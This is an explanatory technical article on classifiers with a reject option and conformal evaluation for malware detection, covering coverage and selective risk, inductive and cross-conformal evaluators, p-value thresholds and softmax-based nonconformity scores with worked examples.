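# Conformal evaluation and classification with rejection: when low-confidence decisions should go to human review

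## Classifiers that can decline to decide

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An ordinary malware scanner, for instance, labels every file harmful or harmless, even a file unlike anything in the data used to build it. A classifier with a reject option can instead withhold a prediction that looks unreliable (rejection, or abstention) and hand the case to a human reviewer (deferral). Conformal evaluation, a statistical method developed for malware, is one way to choose which predictions to reject. It compares each new case with labelled past cases of the predicted class, and rejects the prediction if the new case looks too unusual among them.

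A classifier that must label every file malicious or benign has to guess on the doubtful ones, and some of those guesses block a legitimate program or let an infection through. Letting it decline to decide avoids some of these mistakes but creates work for human reviewers. Google says that automated systems on its app store, Google Play, filter out violations at scale and escalate some apps to human reviewers when there are signs of a possible violation. Reviewers are scarce, though. *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) puts the intake of a typical antivirus company at more than 350,000 suspicious programs a day, and cites a report that professional analysts often classify a file in under 30 seconds. At 30 seconds each, deferring one file in a hundred would still create about 29 hours of work every day. The largest services handle far more, with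 Google (2026) reporting that Play Protect scans over 350 billion Android apps daily.

Human analysts also use different evidence from classifiers. Aonzo and colleagues had 110 people, 38 of them experts, classify 20 suspicious files in an online game in which viewing each piece of information used up points. The players mostly chose records of what a program did when it ran. Two machine-learning classifiers often relied on static properties of the file, and the highest-ranked were its stored icons, menus and similar resources, which people almost never consulted. With all the information available, the classifiers did about as well as an average expert. A human reviewer may therefore be useful even when no more accurate overall than the classifier, because the reviewer considers different evidence.

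A small number of reviews can improve a classifier substantially. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) tested a detector on 1.1 million files that users had submitted over two and a half years to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through dozens of antivirus products. Without reviewers, the detector caught 72% of malware while wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless files. With 10 reviews a day it caught 77%, and with 80 it caught 89%. The reviewers were simulated using the results of antivirus scans from at least eight months later. When the simulated reviewers missed one malicious file in ten and wrongly flagged one harmless file in twenty, detection with 80 reviews a day fell to 82%. The new labels were used to retrain the detector each week, so the gain reflects better training data and doesn't measure how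 many of the detector's individual mistakes a reviewer would have caught.

### Training, scores and thresholds

Developers build a classifier by training it on labelled examples. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) describes the usual set-up for malware detection, in which each file is represented as a list of numbers called features and labelled 1 for malware or 0 for benign. The trained detector gives each new file a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the file is malware. It then assigns a label by comparing the score with a decision threshold.

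The labels are themselves partly guesswork. *EMBER2024* (2025), a public malware dataset, labels a file benign if no antivirus product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission to VirusTotal, and malicious if five or more unrelated products did. A file with two detections fits neither rule. Waiting improves the labels because antivirus products catch up with new malware over time, but a scanner in use must train on poorer labels than researchers can collect later. Miller and colleagues measured 91% detection when they trained on late labels and 72% when they trained on labels available at the time.

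A neural network that chooses among several classes often ends with a softmax step, which converts its raw outputs into positive numbers, one for each class, that sum to one. Google's teaching page *Neural networks* gives the example of a pear photograph with softmax outputs of 0.63 for pear, 0.19 for apple, 0.12 for orange and 0.06 for grape. The network predicts "pear", and the maximum softmax probability is 0.63. That number can serve as a confidence score, which is any number used to rank predictions from most to least trustworthy. A confidence score need not be an accurate probability. The network would also give a photograph of a bicycle four fruit numbers that sum to one, and one of them could be large.

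A rejection threshold, unlike a decision threshold, lets a classifier withhold a prediction. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails with estimated spam probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51. With a decision threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder. Raising that threshold to 0.95 moves the second email to the inbox, although its estimated probability of being spam is still 0.51. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes a common rejection rule in which the classifier picks the class with the largest estimated probability, but withholds the prediction if that probability, its confidence score, is below a threshold *t*. With *t* at 0.95, the first email goes to the spam folder and the second goes to a person for review.

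### Ten predictions

Suppose a scanner has labelled ten files. Here they are in order of confidence score, with two mistakes among them.

| Rank | Confidence score | Prediction | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | harmful | harmful |
| 2 | 0.98 | harmless | harmless |
| 3 | 0.97 | harmless | harmless |
| 4 | 0.95 | harmful | harmful |
| 5 | 0.91 | harmful | **harmless** |
| 6 | 0.88 | harmless | harmless |
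| 7 | 0.82 | harmful | harmful |
| 8 | 0.74 | harmless | harmless |
| 9 | 0.63 | harmless | **harmful** |
| 10 | 0.55 | harmless | harmless |

Coverage is the share of cases whose predictions are accepted. Selective risk is the error rate among those predictions. Without rejection, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 2/10, or 20%. Rejecting every prediction whose score falls below a threshold gives the following results.

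| Rejection threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Mistakes among rejected files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8/10 = 80% | 1/8 = 12.5% | 1 of 2 |
| 0.90 | 5/10 = 50% | 1/5 = 20% | 1 of 5 |
| 0.95 | 4/10 = 40% | 0/4 = 0% | 2 of 6 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 sends three more files to the analyst, all of which the scanner had classified correctly. Selective risk climbs back to where it started because the mistake at rank 5 has a high score and is still accepted. A perfect ranking would have put both mistakes at the bottom, giving no errors at 80% coverage.

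The last column shows what the analyst gains from reviewing the rejected files. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a measure called rejection quality, which compares the share of mistakes among rejected cases with the share in the whole dataset. At the 0.90 threshold the two shares are equal, so the analyst would catch as many mistakes, on average, by reviewing five files picked at random. A single threshold can therefore make a method look better or worse than it is, and researchers often plot selective risk against coverage across the whole range of thresholds.

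Error rates also hide which kind of mistake occurred. Taking "harmful" as the positive class, the ten files divide into:

- three true positives, harmful files that the scanner labelled harmful;
- one false positive, the harmless file at rank 5;
- one false negative, the harmful file at rank 9;
- five true negatives, harmless files that the scanner labelled harmless.

Google defines precision as true positives divided by everything the classifier labelled positive, here 3/4. Recall, or the detection rate, is true positives divided by all actual positives, also 3/4. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the classifier wrongly flagged, 1/6. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it stays close to the lower of the two. Malware researchers have reason to prefer F1 to accuracy because, if 1% of files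 are harmful, a scanner that labels every file harmless is 99% accurate but detects no malware.

Rejection can raise recall and F1 without the scanner detecting any more infections. At the 0.70 threshold, the scanner's one missed infection goes to the analyst, so recall on the accepted files rises to 3/3 and F1 rises from 0.75 to about 0.86. Whether the infection gets through now depends on the analyst, but an F1 score computed only on accepted files does not include the analyst's decision.

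### Ambiguity and novelty

A prediction can be unreliable for two different reasons. The first is ambiguity, where the case lies between classes, and withholding a prediction for this reason is called ambiguity rejection. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, note that a request to read a phone's contacts is suspicious in a torch app and ordinary in a messaging app. If the features record the request but not the app's purpose, harmful and harmless apps will overlap, and more examples with the same features will not separate them. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that ambiguity also arises when the classifier is too simple for the true pattern, for instance when it can draw only a straight boundary where the real one is curved.

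Novelty rejection withholds a prediction because the case resembles nothing in the training data. The case may be a kind of file that nobody had collected, an input that an attacker built to mislead the classifier, or the product of a broken sensor. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) describes a system that names the hacking group behind a piece of malware. In the hardest test, 87% of the samples came from 60 groups that were absent from training, so any group name would have been wrong for them. The system abstained on 94% of those samples. The remaining 6% still made up about 5% of the whole test set, while samples from known groups made up only 13%. Even if the system had named every known group correctly, more than a quarter of the names it gave would have been wrong.

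A score that finds ambiguous cases can miss novel ones. Hendrickx and colleagues say standard neural networks allow ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection, because they learn how features relate to classes but not how common each kind of input is. A very strange file may be far from the boundary between harmful and harmless, and so receive a high maximum softmax probability. Methods that only measure distance from the training data can flag that file, but they usually can't tell when a familiar-looking file is ambiguous. Conformal evaluation is meant to detect unfamiliar cases by comparing them with past examples, and its success depends heavily on how it measures strangeness.

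### Exchangeability and drift

Comparing new cases with old ones makes most sense if both come from the same source. The formal version of this condition, exchangeability, is that all orderings of the past and new examples are equally probable. Under this assumption, if someone shuffled last year's files together with today's, no one could work out the original order from their contents. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the standard assumption in machine learning, that examples are independent draws from a single distribution.

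Malware routinely breaks the assumption that the data a classifier receives in use will resemble the data it learned from. Malware writers make money by evading detection, so they disguise their programs and look for new methods of attack. Aonzo and colleagues cite a figure of 41% for the share of malware families seen in 2019 that were new. A change between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift, or drift. Barbero and colleagues distinguish changes in the features (certain system calls become more frequent), changes in the proportions of the classes (malware becomes more common), and changes in the relation between features and classes (a new malware family has features indistinguishable from those of benign apps). Security researchers tend to call all of these "concept drift" because it is very hard to work out how much error each one causes.

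The indistinguishable family is hard to detect with any method that looks for unusual files, because its files do not look unusual. A classifier will label them harmless, and comparing them with past harmless files will not overturn that prediction unless someone adds features that reveal the difference.

### From character recognition to malware

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters corrupted by bad printing or electrical noise, and looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. VisionBib's bibliography *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* credits that paper with introducing rejection to classification. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave a general relation between errors and rejections under the best possible rule, which rejects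 a case when even its most probable class is not probable enough. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. It outputs a set of possible labels, with an error rate that the user chooses in advance. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, used the same statistical tools to judge the predictions of an existing classifier, and applied them to Android and Windows malware to spot ageing models before their performance collapsed. Their conformal evaluator needed so much computation that Barbero and colleagues considered it impractical. Barbero's group explained theoretically why the method works and proposed two versions that need less computation. One of these, the inductive conformal evaluator, trains the classifier once and compares new cases with a separate set of labelled examples.

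## How an inductive conformal evaluator works

An inductive conformal evaluator (ICE) decides only whether to accept the label that a classifier predicts. Building and running an ICE takes six steps.

1. Split the labelled examples into a proper training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the classifier on the proper training set only.
3. Give every calibration example a nonconformity score, which is higher the less the example resembles its class.
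4. Convert scores into p-values. The p-value of a prediction is the share of calibration examples of the predicted class that are at least as strange as the case in hand.
5. Choose a rejection threshold for each class by trying thresholds out on the calibration set.
6. For each new case, let the classifier predict a class, compute the p-value for that class, and reject the prediction if the p-value is below the class's threshold.

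### Splitting the data

The calibration set has to stay out of training because classifiers tend to be overconfident about examples they were trained on. Otherwise, new files would look strange by comparison even if malware had not changed. But the classifier can't learn from files held back for calibration. With too few training examples, it is too weak to make confident predictions, and with too few calibration examples, the comparison becomes unreliable. Vovk (2012), in *Cross-conformal predictors*, describes two parts training to one part calibration as the most standard split.

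The number of calibration examples in each class matters more than the total. If one file in ten is malicious, 1,000 calibration files include about 100 malicious ones, so a p-value for malware can only change in steps of about 0.01. Barbero and colleagues also warn that an ICE may do worse than an evaluator that calibrates on all the data, or better because of a lucky split.

Their pseudocode doesn't match their prose description of the method. In the prose, the classifier trains once, on the proper training set, which matches Vovk's definition of inductive conformal prediction. The calibration loop in the pseudocode instead fits a new classifier for every calibration example, using the rest of the calibration set. *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments* (Pendlebury, 2021), a thesis by one of the same researchers, contains the same loop. An implementation that followed this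 loop literally would need as many fits as there are calibration examples, and the p-values used to set the thresholds would come from different classifiers than the one in service.

### Scoring strangeness

Barbero and colleagues write the nonconformity score of a case *z* as

α = *A*(*B*, *z*)

where *B* is a collection of past examples and *A*, the nonconformity measure, returns a larger number the less *z* resembles them. One simple measure averages the examples of a class and returns the distance from that average to *z*. Other measures come from the classifier itself. A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on the label, and its score can be the share of trees that vote against the class. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary. Its score can be minus the distance to that boundary, which makes the cases nearest the boundary the strangest.

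For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the simplest choice is

α = −*f*<sub>y</sub>(*x*)

where *f*<sub>y</sub>(*x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to class *y* for file *x*. A probability of 0.99 becomes a score of −0.99, and a probability of 0.55 becomes −0.55, which is larger and therefore stranger. Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, points out that changing the sign turns any measure of similarity into a nonconformity score. The method does need a number to work with, though. A signature matcher that reports only "found" or "not found" gives an evaluator nothing to rank.

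The rest of the algorithm runs with any nonconformity measure, but if the measure is bad, the p-values won't separate right predictions from wrong ones. Shafer and Vovk (2008) make a similar point about prediction sets in their *Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*. The sets' guarantee holds for every measure, but their usefulness depends on the measure chosen.

### From scores to p-values

Suppose the calibration set has ten malicious and ten benign files, and the classifier gave their true classes these probabilities.

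| Class | Probability of the true class | Files at or below 0.80 | p-value at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | .99 .98 .97 .95 .93 .90 .85 .78 .66 .55 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |
| Benign | .999 .998 .997 .995 .99 .98 .97 .95 .90 .70 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |

Suppose the classifier predicts that a new file is malware with probability 0.80. Three malicious calibration files had a probability that low or lower, so the p-value is 0.3. If the classifier had predicted benign with the same probability, only one benign calibration file, the one at 0.70, would have counted, and the p-value would have been 0.1. With a threshold of 0.25 for both classes, the evaluator accepts the malware prediction but would reject the benign one. The results differ because this classifier usually gives higher probabilities for benign files than for malicious ones, so 0.80 is fairly ordinary for malware but unusually low for a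 benign file.

In general, if the classifier predicts class *ŷ* and the calibration set has *n* examples of that class, with scores α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>n</sub>, then

*p* = (number of α<sub>i</sub> ≥ α) / *n*

where α is the new case's score. Jordaney calls this the label-conditional p-value because it uses examples of one class only. The alternative compares the new case with the whole calibration set. In the example, four files out of twenty are at or below 0.80, so the pooled p-value is 0.2 whichever class the classifier predicts, and the evaluator would reject both predictions. Conformal evaluators use the label-conditional version to set rejection thresholds.

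A p-value of 0.3 means that 30% of the malicious calibration files looked at least as strange as the file being tested, not that the prediction has a 30% chance of being right. Ordinary members of a class have p-values spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so even correct predictions have an average p-value of only about 0.5.

Vovk's version of the formula adds one to the numerator and the denominator:

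*p* = (number of α<sub>i</sub> ≥ α, plus 1) / (*n* + 1)

The correction counts the new case as one of the examples, since it is always at least as strange as itself. The two p-values in the example become 4/11, or about 0.36, and 2/11, or about 0.18, and a threshold of 0.25 gives the same decisions as before. The corrected p-value can never be zero, and conformal prediction's error guarantee is proved for this version. With a thousand calibration examples in the class, the correction changes the p-value by less than 0.001, but with ten it can change it by up to 0.09, so it matters most for rare classes.

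Jordaney also uses a smoothed p-value, which multiplies the number of tied scores by a random number between 0 and 1. A file predicted to be malware with probability exactly 0.78 has a p-value of 0.3 under the plain formula. Its smoothed p-value is a random number between 0.2 and 0.3, so the file would pass a threshold of 0.25 about half the time. The plain formula is probably better for a service that has to explain its decisions.

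### Credibility and conformal confidence

The p-value of the predicted class is called credibility. Conformal confidence uses the p-values of all the other classes:

credibility = *p*<sub>ŷ</sub>

conformal confidence = 1 − (largest *p*<sub>y</sub> among classes *y* other than *ŷ*)

Conformal prediction defines credibility and confidence slightly differently. A conformal predictor chooses the class with the largest p-value as its label, and that p-value is its credibility. A conformal evaluator takes its label from a separate classifier, which may have chosen a class with a smaller p-value. Barbero and colleagues say the two definitions are equivalent in practice if the nonconformity measure is reasonable.

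In principle, credibility and conformal confidence indicate different problems. Jordaney interprets low credibility with high conformal confidence as a sign that a case fits its predicted class badly but fits no other class better, as a new kind of malware might. High credibility with low conformal confidence suggests that a case is ambiguous because it would fit at least two classes.

The distinction mostly disappears when there are two classes and the score is minus the class probability. The file that the classifier called malware with probability 0.80 has a benign probability of 0.20. No benign calibration file had a benign probability that low, so the benign p-value is 0 and conformal confidence is 1. A more doubtful file, with probabilities of 0.55 for malware and 0.45 for benign, also has a conformal confidence of 1, and only its credibility of 0.1 reflects the doubt. The two probabilities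 always sum to one, so neither credibility nor conformal confidence can fall as the probability of the predicted class rises. A stricter threshold on credibility could therefore reject every file that a threshold on conformal confidence rejects.

Barbero and colleagues found that setting thresholds on both numbers helped their ICE but made little difference to their other evaluators. Adding the second set of thresholds makes good values as hard to find as doubling the number of classes would. They conclude that credibility alone is enough for good results.

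### Choosing the thresholds

The threshold of 0.25 in the example was arbitrary. A simple way to choose one is to look at the p-values of correctly classified calibration examples and take the first quartile, the value that a quarter of them fall below. Barbero and colleagues treat the choice as a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise *F*(*Y*, *Ŷ*, *P*; *T*) subject to *G*(*Y*, *Ŷ*, *P*; *T*) ≥ *C*

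Here *Y* holds the true labels of the calibration examples, *Ŷ* the predicted labels, *P* the p-values and *T* one threshold for each class. The search maximises *F* while keeping *G* at or above the limit *C*. In the main experiments, *F* is the F1 score of the accepted predictions, and the constraint keeps the share of rejected predictions under 15%. Without a constraint, the search could reach a very high F1 score by accepting only a few of the safest predictions.

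Barbero and colleagues chose a 15% limit on rejections to keep the workload manageable for reviewers. On their dataset, that is about 20 apps a day, well below the 80 that Miller and colleagues estimated an average company could label. But the limit applies only to the calibration data. If later files are more unusual than those, more p-values fall below the thresholds and the rejection rate rises above 15%, so Barbero and colleagues advise treating the limit as a rough estimate.

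A team with very few reviewers can instead minimise rejections while keeping the F1 score on the calibration set at 0.8 or more. In Jordaney's earlier formulation, the analyst fixes either the desired performance or the share of predictions to accept, and a search then finds the thresholds that maximise the other.

The search can only learn where to reject from the classifier's mistakes on the calibration set, and an accurate classifier makes few of them. In the toy calibration set, thresholds of 0.25 would reject the two lowest-scoring files in each class, or four of the twenty, which exceeds the 15% limit. Thresholds of 0.15 would reject one in each class and stay within the limit. But the classifier labelled all twenty files correctly, so the F1 score is already perfect without rejection. Barbero and colleagues' search breaks ties in favour of accepting more predictions, so it would set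 both thresholds to zero and never reject anything.

The original system, by Jordaney and colleagues, used a grid search, which tests every combination of thresholds at a chosen spacing. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of classes. With 100 candidate values per class, two classes need 10,000 trials, and eight malware families would need 10<sup>16</sup>. Barbero and colleagues replaced the grid with random search:

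- start with every threshold at zero, which accepts everything;
- draw a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each class;
- keep the new set if it satisfies the constraint and improves *F*, or if it leaves *F* unchanged and improves *G*;
- stop after a fixed number of draws, or earlier if a long run of draws brings no improvement.

The researchers compared the two searches by training and calibrating on one month of Android apps and testing on the following 59 months. The grid search covered 1,317,520 combinations, while the random search was limited to 10,000. Both sets of thresholds eliminated false negatives and raised the F1 score from 0.95 to 0.99. The researchers saw no significant difference between them, although the grid search left 2,187 false positives and the random search left 3,259.

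Those false positives seem to be malicious apps that the detector passed as harmless. Without rejection, the same comparison lists 19,486 false negatives and a recall of 0.92, which implies well over 200,000 positive cases. The dataset has 26,387 malicious apps and 232,848 benign ones, so the figures fit only if "positive" means benign. If so, the thresholds from random search let through about 1,070 more malicious apps than the grid's did. The comparison gives no rejection rates, so the grid's thresholds may have let through fewer just because they rejected more decisions.

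With only two classes, neither method is necessary. P-values from ten calibration files can take only 11 different values, so 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of thresholds cover every possible outcome in the toy example. With 100 malicious and 900 benign calibration files, a computer could check all 91,001 pairs. Random search becomes more useful as the number of classes grows.

### Checking the separation

Thresholds can work only if wrong predictions tend to have lower p-values than right ones. Developers can check this before deployment with what Jordaney calls an alpha assessment. Barbero and colleagues' version plots the p-values of the calibration examples for each class, separating correct from incorrect predictions. If the two groups barely overlap, a threshold between them will reject most mistakes and few correct predictions. If they overlap heavily, the nonconformity measure is a poor fit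 for the data, and no search will find a good threshold. An accurate classifier may make too few mistakes to plot. Barbero and colleagues say it is then standard to use p-values for every class instead of only the predicted one.

Jordaney ran a similar check on two existing systems, comparing average credibility for correct and incorrect predictions. For Drebin, an SVM-based Android malware detector, average credibility was about 0.5 for correct predictions and below 0.2 for incorrect ones. Conformal confidence was above 0.9 for both, so it did not help to tell them apart. BotFinder, which assigns network traffic to botnet families, did worse. Its mistakes involving one family, Bifrose, had very high conformal confidence and high credibility, so a credibility threshold would have accepted many of them.

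### Four evaluators and their costs

The inductive evaluator is one of four designs that Barbero and colleagues compare. All four use the same scores, p-values and thresholds, but they differ in which examples they calibrate on and how often they train the classifier.

The original design, the transductive conformal evaluator, removes one training example, trains the classifier on all the others, predicts the removed example's label and computes a p-value for that prediction. It repeats this for every example, chooses thresholds from the p-values, and then trains a final classifier on the full training set for use on new cases. Every example contributes to both training and calibration, but each one requires a separate fit. In Barbero and colleagues' main experiment, a single fit took about ten minutes, and they estimated the total at 1.9 CPU years, or roughly 100,000 fits.

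Some classifiers reduce the computation needed. Jordaney notes that one run of an SVM can supply all the scores for a p-value. Even so, analysing about 129,000 Android apps took just over 18 days on a four-core desktop processor and about three days on a 23-core server chip. Jordaney considered this tolerable because the framework was meant for assessing classifiers offline, before deployment, but it would be much less so for a team that retrains its detector every day.

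The approximate transductive evaluator leaves examples out in batches. With ten batches, it trains ten classifiers for calibration and a final one for use. This relies on a classifier trained without a whole batch being close to one trained without a single example. Barbero and colleagues expect that to hold for stable methods, such as linear classifiers, but consider it a less safe assumption for methods whose decision boundary moves a lot when the training data change. Using more batches improves the approximation but saves less computation.

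The cross-conformal evaluator in effect runs several ICEs. Each fold serves once as the calibration set for a classifier trained on the other folds. Unlike the approximate transductive evaluator, it keeps all these classifiers, each with its own calibration set and thresholds. For each new case, every classifier predicts a label and its evaluator votes to accept or reject. The majority vote decides, and an operator can later require a larger majority without recalibrating.

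| Evaluator | Calibration examples | Classifiers trained | CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transductive | every training example, one at a time | one per example, plus a final one | 1.9 years (estimate) |
| Approximate transductive | every training example, in ten batches | ten, plus a final one | 46.1 hours |
| Inductive | one separate set | one | 11.5 hours |
| Cross-conformal | every training example, in ten batches | ten, all kept | about 36 hours |

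The inductive evaluator took 11.5 hours to run, but its single fit took only about ten minutes, so most of the time must have gone on other work, such as computing p-values and searching for thresholds. The cross-conformal evaluator used about three times as much processor time but finished just as quickly because its folds ran in parallel. It also needs memory for ten classifiers. Barbero and colleagues recommend the inductive version where resources are limited or models change daily, and the cross-conformal version where a team has the computing power and wants steadier decisions.

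The published description is inconsistent about tied votes, which can occur with ten folds when five evaluators vote to accept and five to reject. A tie leads to rejection under the rule in the text, which requires more than half the votes for acceptance, but to acceptance under the pseudocode. The pseudocode rules out ties by requiring an odd number of folds, but the experiments used ten. The pseudocode also counts votes to accept without checking that the classifiers predicted the same label, so an implementer has to add that check.

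The evaluator is modelled on Vovk's cross-conformal predictor, which pools counts from the folds instead of taking a vote. The predictor counts the calibration examples across all folds that are at least as strange as the new case, and converts the total into a single p-value close to the average of the separate ones. This average reflects the size of each p-value, whereas a vote uses only whether each one exceeds its threshold. If six folds give p-values just above their thresholds and four give p-values near zero, the majority vote accepts the case, but the averaged p-value would be low enough to cast doubt on it. In Vovk's tests on a spam dataset, pooling gave higher and more stable confidence values than a single split, although cross-conformal prediction lacks the inductive method's proof of validity.

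### P-values against raw scores

An ICE converts scores into p-values, but within a single predicted class this conversion has almost no effect on which predictions the evaluator rejects.

Once calibration is over, the calibration scores for a class are fixed. The p-value of a new case then depends only on its own score α, and it can only stay level or fall as α rises. It is a step function, dropping each time α passes a calibration score. For a threshold τ above zero, let *k* be *n*τ rounded up to a whole number. The p-value is at least τ when at least *k* calibration scores are as high as α or higher, which happens exactly when α is no greater than the *k*-th highest calibration score. So

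accept if *p* ≥ τ

is the same rule as

accept if α ≤ α<sub>(k)</sub>

where α<sub>(k)</sub> is the *k*-th highest calibration score in the predicted class.

In the worked example, *n* is 10 and τ is 0.25, so *k* is 3. The third-lowest probability is 0.78 among the malicious calibration files and 0.95 among the benign ones. The evaluator therefore makes the same decisions as a simpler rule that accepts malware predictions with a probability of at least 0.78 and benign predictions with a probability of at least 0.95. A developer could write those two thresholds into the software and discard the calibration set.

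A probability threshold can also separate two predictions that have the same p-value, which a p-value threshold can't do. For example, malware predictions with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.84 both have a p-value of 0.3 because no malicious calibration file lies between them, but a probability threshold of 0.80 would separate them. This difference between the thresholds shrinks as the calibration set grows. Ties are the other exception, since a threshold on smoothed p-values can accept one file and reject another with the same score.

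The same reasoning covers any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. Barbero and colleagues note that such transformations leave p-values unchanged, so minus the probability and minus its logarithm give the same p-values. Jordaney makes the same point about Platt scaling, a common way of turning an SVM's distances into probabilities.

Both nevertheless report that p-value thresholds work better than probability thresholds on drifting malware. If the two methods use the same trained classifier, rank the examples within each class in the same order and have a separate threshold for each class, the conversion to p-values can't explain the difference. The cause would have to be something else, such as differently trained classifiers or a search that finds better thresholds on one scale than on the other.

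The threshold search is a plausible explanation. Nine of the ten benign calibration files have probabilities of 0.90 or more. A search that draws probability thresholds evenly between 0 and 1 will try a value in that range only one time in ten, whereas nine in ten evenly drawn p-value thresholds correspond to a probability threshold of 0.90 or higher. Searching on the p-value scale is therefore more efficient, although a developer could get the same benefit by using the calibration probabilities as candidate thresholds.

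Jordaney also prefers p-values because they can be low for both classes when a file belongs to neither, whereas probabilities have to sum to one. Both p-values are low for the file with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. But p-values computed from the classifier's probabilities don't help when it gives a strange file a high probability for one class. In the worked example, a file with a benign probability of 0.99 has a benign p-value of 0.6, so the evaluator accepts it. To catch such a file, the evaluator would need a score that uses information the probability doesn't preserve.

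The p-value provides a common scale. A p-value of 0.1 always means that one in ten calibration examples in the predicted class was at least as strange as the file being evaluated, whereas a probability of 0.80 means different things for the two classes in the example, and an SVM's distances are in different units. An evaluator can therefore use one p-value threshold for every class. A threshold of 0.25 rejects two calibration files of each class, while a single probability threshold of 0.80 rejects three malicious files and one benign one. A review team can also put rejected files from several classes or detectors into one queue, with the strangest first.

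## Nonconformity scores from softmax outputs

Most evaluators for neural networks compute their nonconformity scores from the softmax outputs, which the classifier produces anyway. The network's last layer gives each class *k* a number *z*<sub>k</sub>, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

*p*<sub>k</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*z*<sub>K</sub>))

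Suppose a network sorts files into benign, adware and ransomware and gives one file the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives 0.665 for benign, 0.245 for adware and 0.090 for ransomware, so the network predicts benign.

### Four scores

Here are four nonconformity scores for a class *y*, with their values when *y* is benign.

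| Score | Formula | Value for benign |
|---|---|---|
| Minus probability | −*p*<sub>y</sub> | −0.665 |
| Margin | (largest probability among the other classes) − *p*<sub>y</sub> | −0.42 |
| Negative log probability | −log *p*<sub>y</sub> | 0.408 |
| Cumulative | (sum of the probabilities larger than *p*<sub>y</sub>) + *u* × *p*<sub>y</sub> | 0.665 × *u* |

In the cumulative score, *u* is a random number between 0 and 1.

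Minus probability and negative log probability always put cases in the same order, but the margin can give a different order when there are three or more classes. For example, a second file might have probabilities of 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18. Minus probability ranks it as stranger than the first file because its top probability is lower, but the margin score ranks it as less strange because its margin over the runner-up is 0.46, compared with 0.42 for the first file.

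*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that if the softmax outputs were the true class probabilities, the maximum softmax probability would be the best possible confidence score for minimising errors, which is Chow's rule. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reaches the same conclusion assuming only that the top probability is accurate. It adds that the gap between the two largest logits is also optimal if the classes outside the top two have almost no probability. In practice the outputs are only estimates, so the choice between scores has to be made by testing.

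With two classes, the first three scores give the same p-values because they all fall as the probability *p* of class *y* rises. The other class has probability 1 − *p*, so the margin score, for example, is 1 − 2*p*. The developer of a harmful-or-harmless detector therefore can't improve its rejections by switching between these scores.

The cumulative score comes from adaptive prediction sets, a method that lists possible labels. In the example, adware scores 0.665 + 0.245*u* and ransomware scores 0.910 + 0.090*u*. The method keeps every label whose score is below a threshold, so the list is longer when a file's probabilities are spread evenly than when one class dominates.

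The cumulative score is a bad choice, however, for an ICE that thresholds credibility. An ICE scores only the predicted class, whose cumulative score is *u* × *p*<sub>y</sub>. With *u* at 0.5, the file with probability 0.665 scores 0.33 and a file with probability 0.99 scores 0.50, so the more confident prediction looks stranger. *Softmax is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes two later variants that penalise low-ranked labels but leave the top label's score unchanged. These scores make more sense with conformal confidence, which depends on the classes the network did not predict. The runner-up's cumulative score includes the whole probability of the predicted class, so a dominant prediction makes the alternatives look strange, as it should.

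### Why softmax is a weak signal of novelty

Softmax outputs depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits in the example gives 12, 11 and 10, but the outputs are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 because every exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 also give these outputs. A file that matches several classes strongly and a file that matches none of them can therefore have identical softmax outputs.

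Extreme inputs can also push a softmax output towards one. If a file's features were ten times as large and the network responded in proportion, the logits would be 20, 10 and 0, and the benign probability would be 0.99995. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. These networks respond linearly within each region of their inputs, so moving far enough in one direction tends to increase the differences between logits. Akhavan Attar and colleagues collect more than a dozen published criticisms of softmax as a measure of uncertainty, including Hein and colleagues' (2019) conclusion that softmax cannot identify inputs far from the training data.

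One remedy is to use the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. Akhavan Attar and colleagues measure it with an energy score, which in its simplest form is

*E* = log(exp(*z*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*z*<sub>K</sub>))

The three sets of logits with identical softmax outputs have energies of 2.4, 12.4 and −7.6. Higher energy here means a more familiar input; physicists would call this quantity negative free energy. In a real example, a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes gave two photographs top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998. It classified the first correctly, and that photograph's energy was 32.49. It misclassified the second, ranking the true class 27th, and that photograph's energy was 14.08.

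The method multiplies an existing nonconformity score by a smoothed, always-positive version of the energy. If the existing score is minus the softmax probability, the two photographs' nearly equal scores would become about −32.5 and −14.1. The misclassified photograph would have the higher score, −14.1, and so look much stranger than the other.

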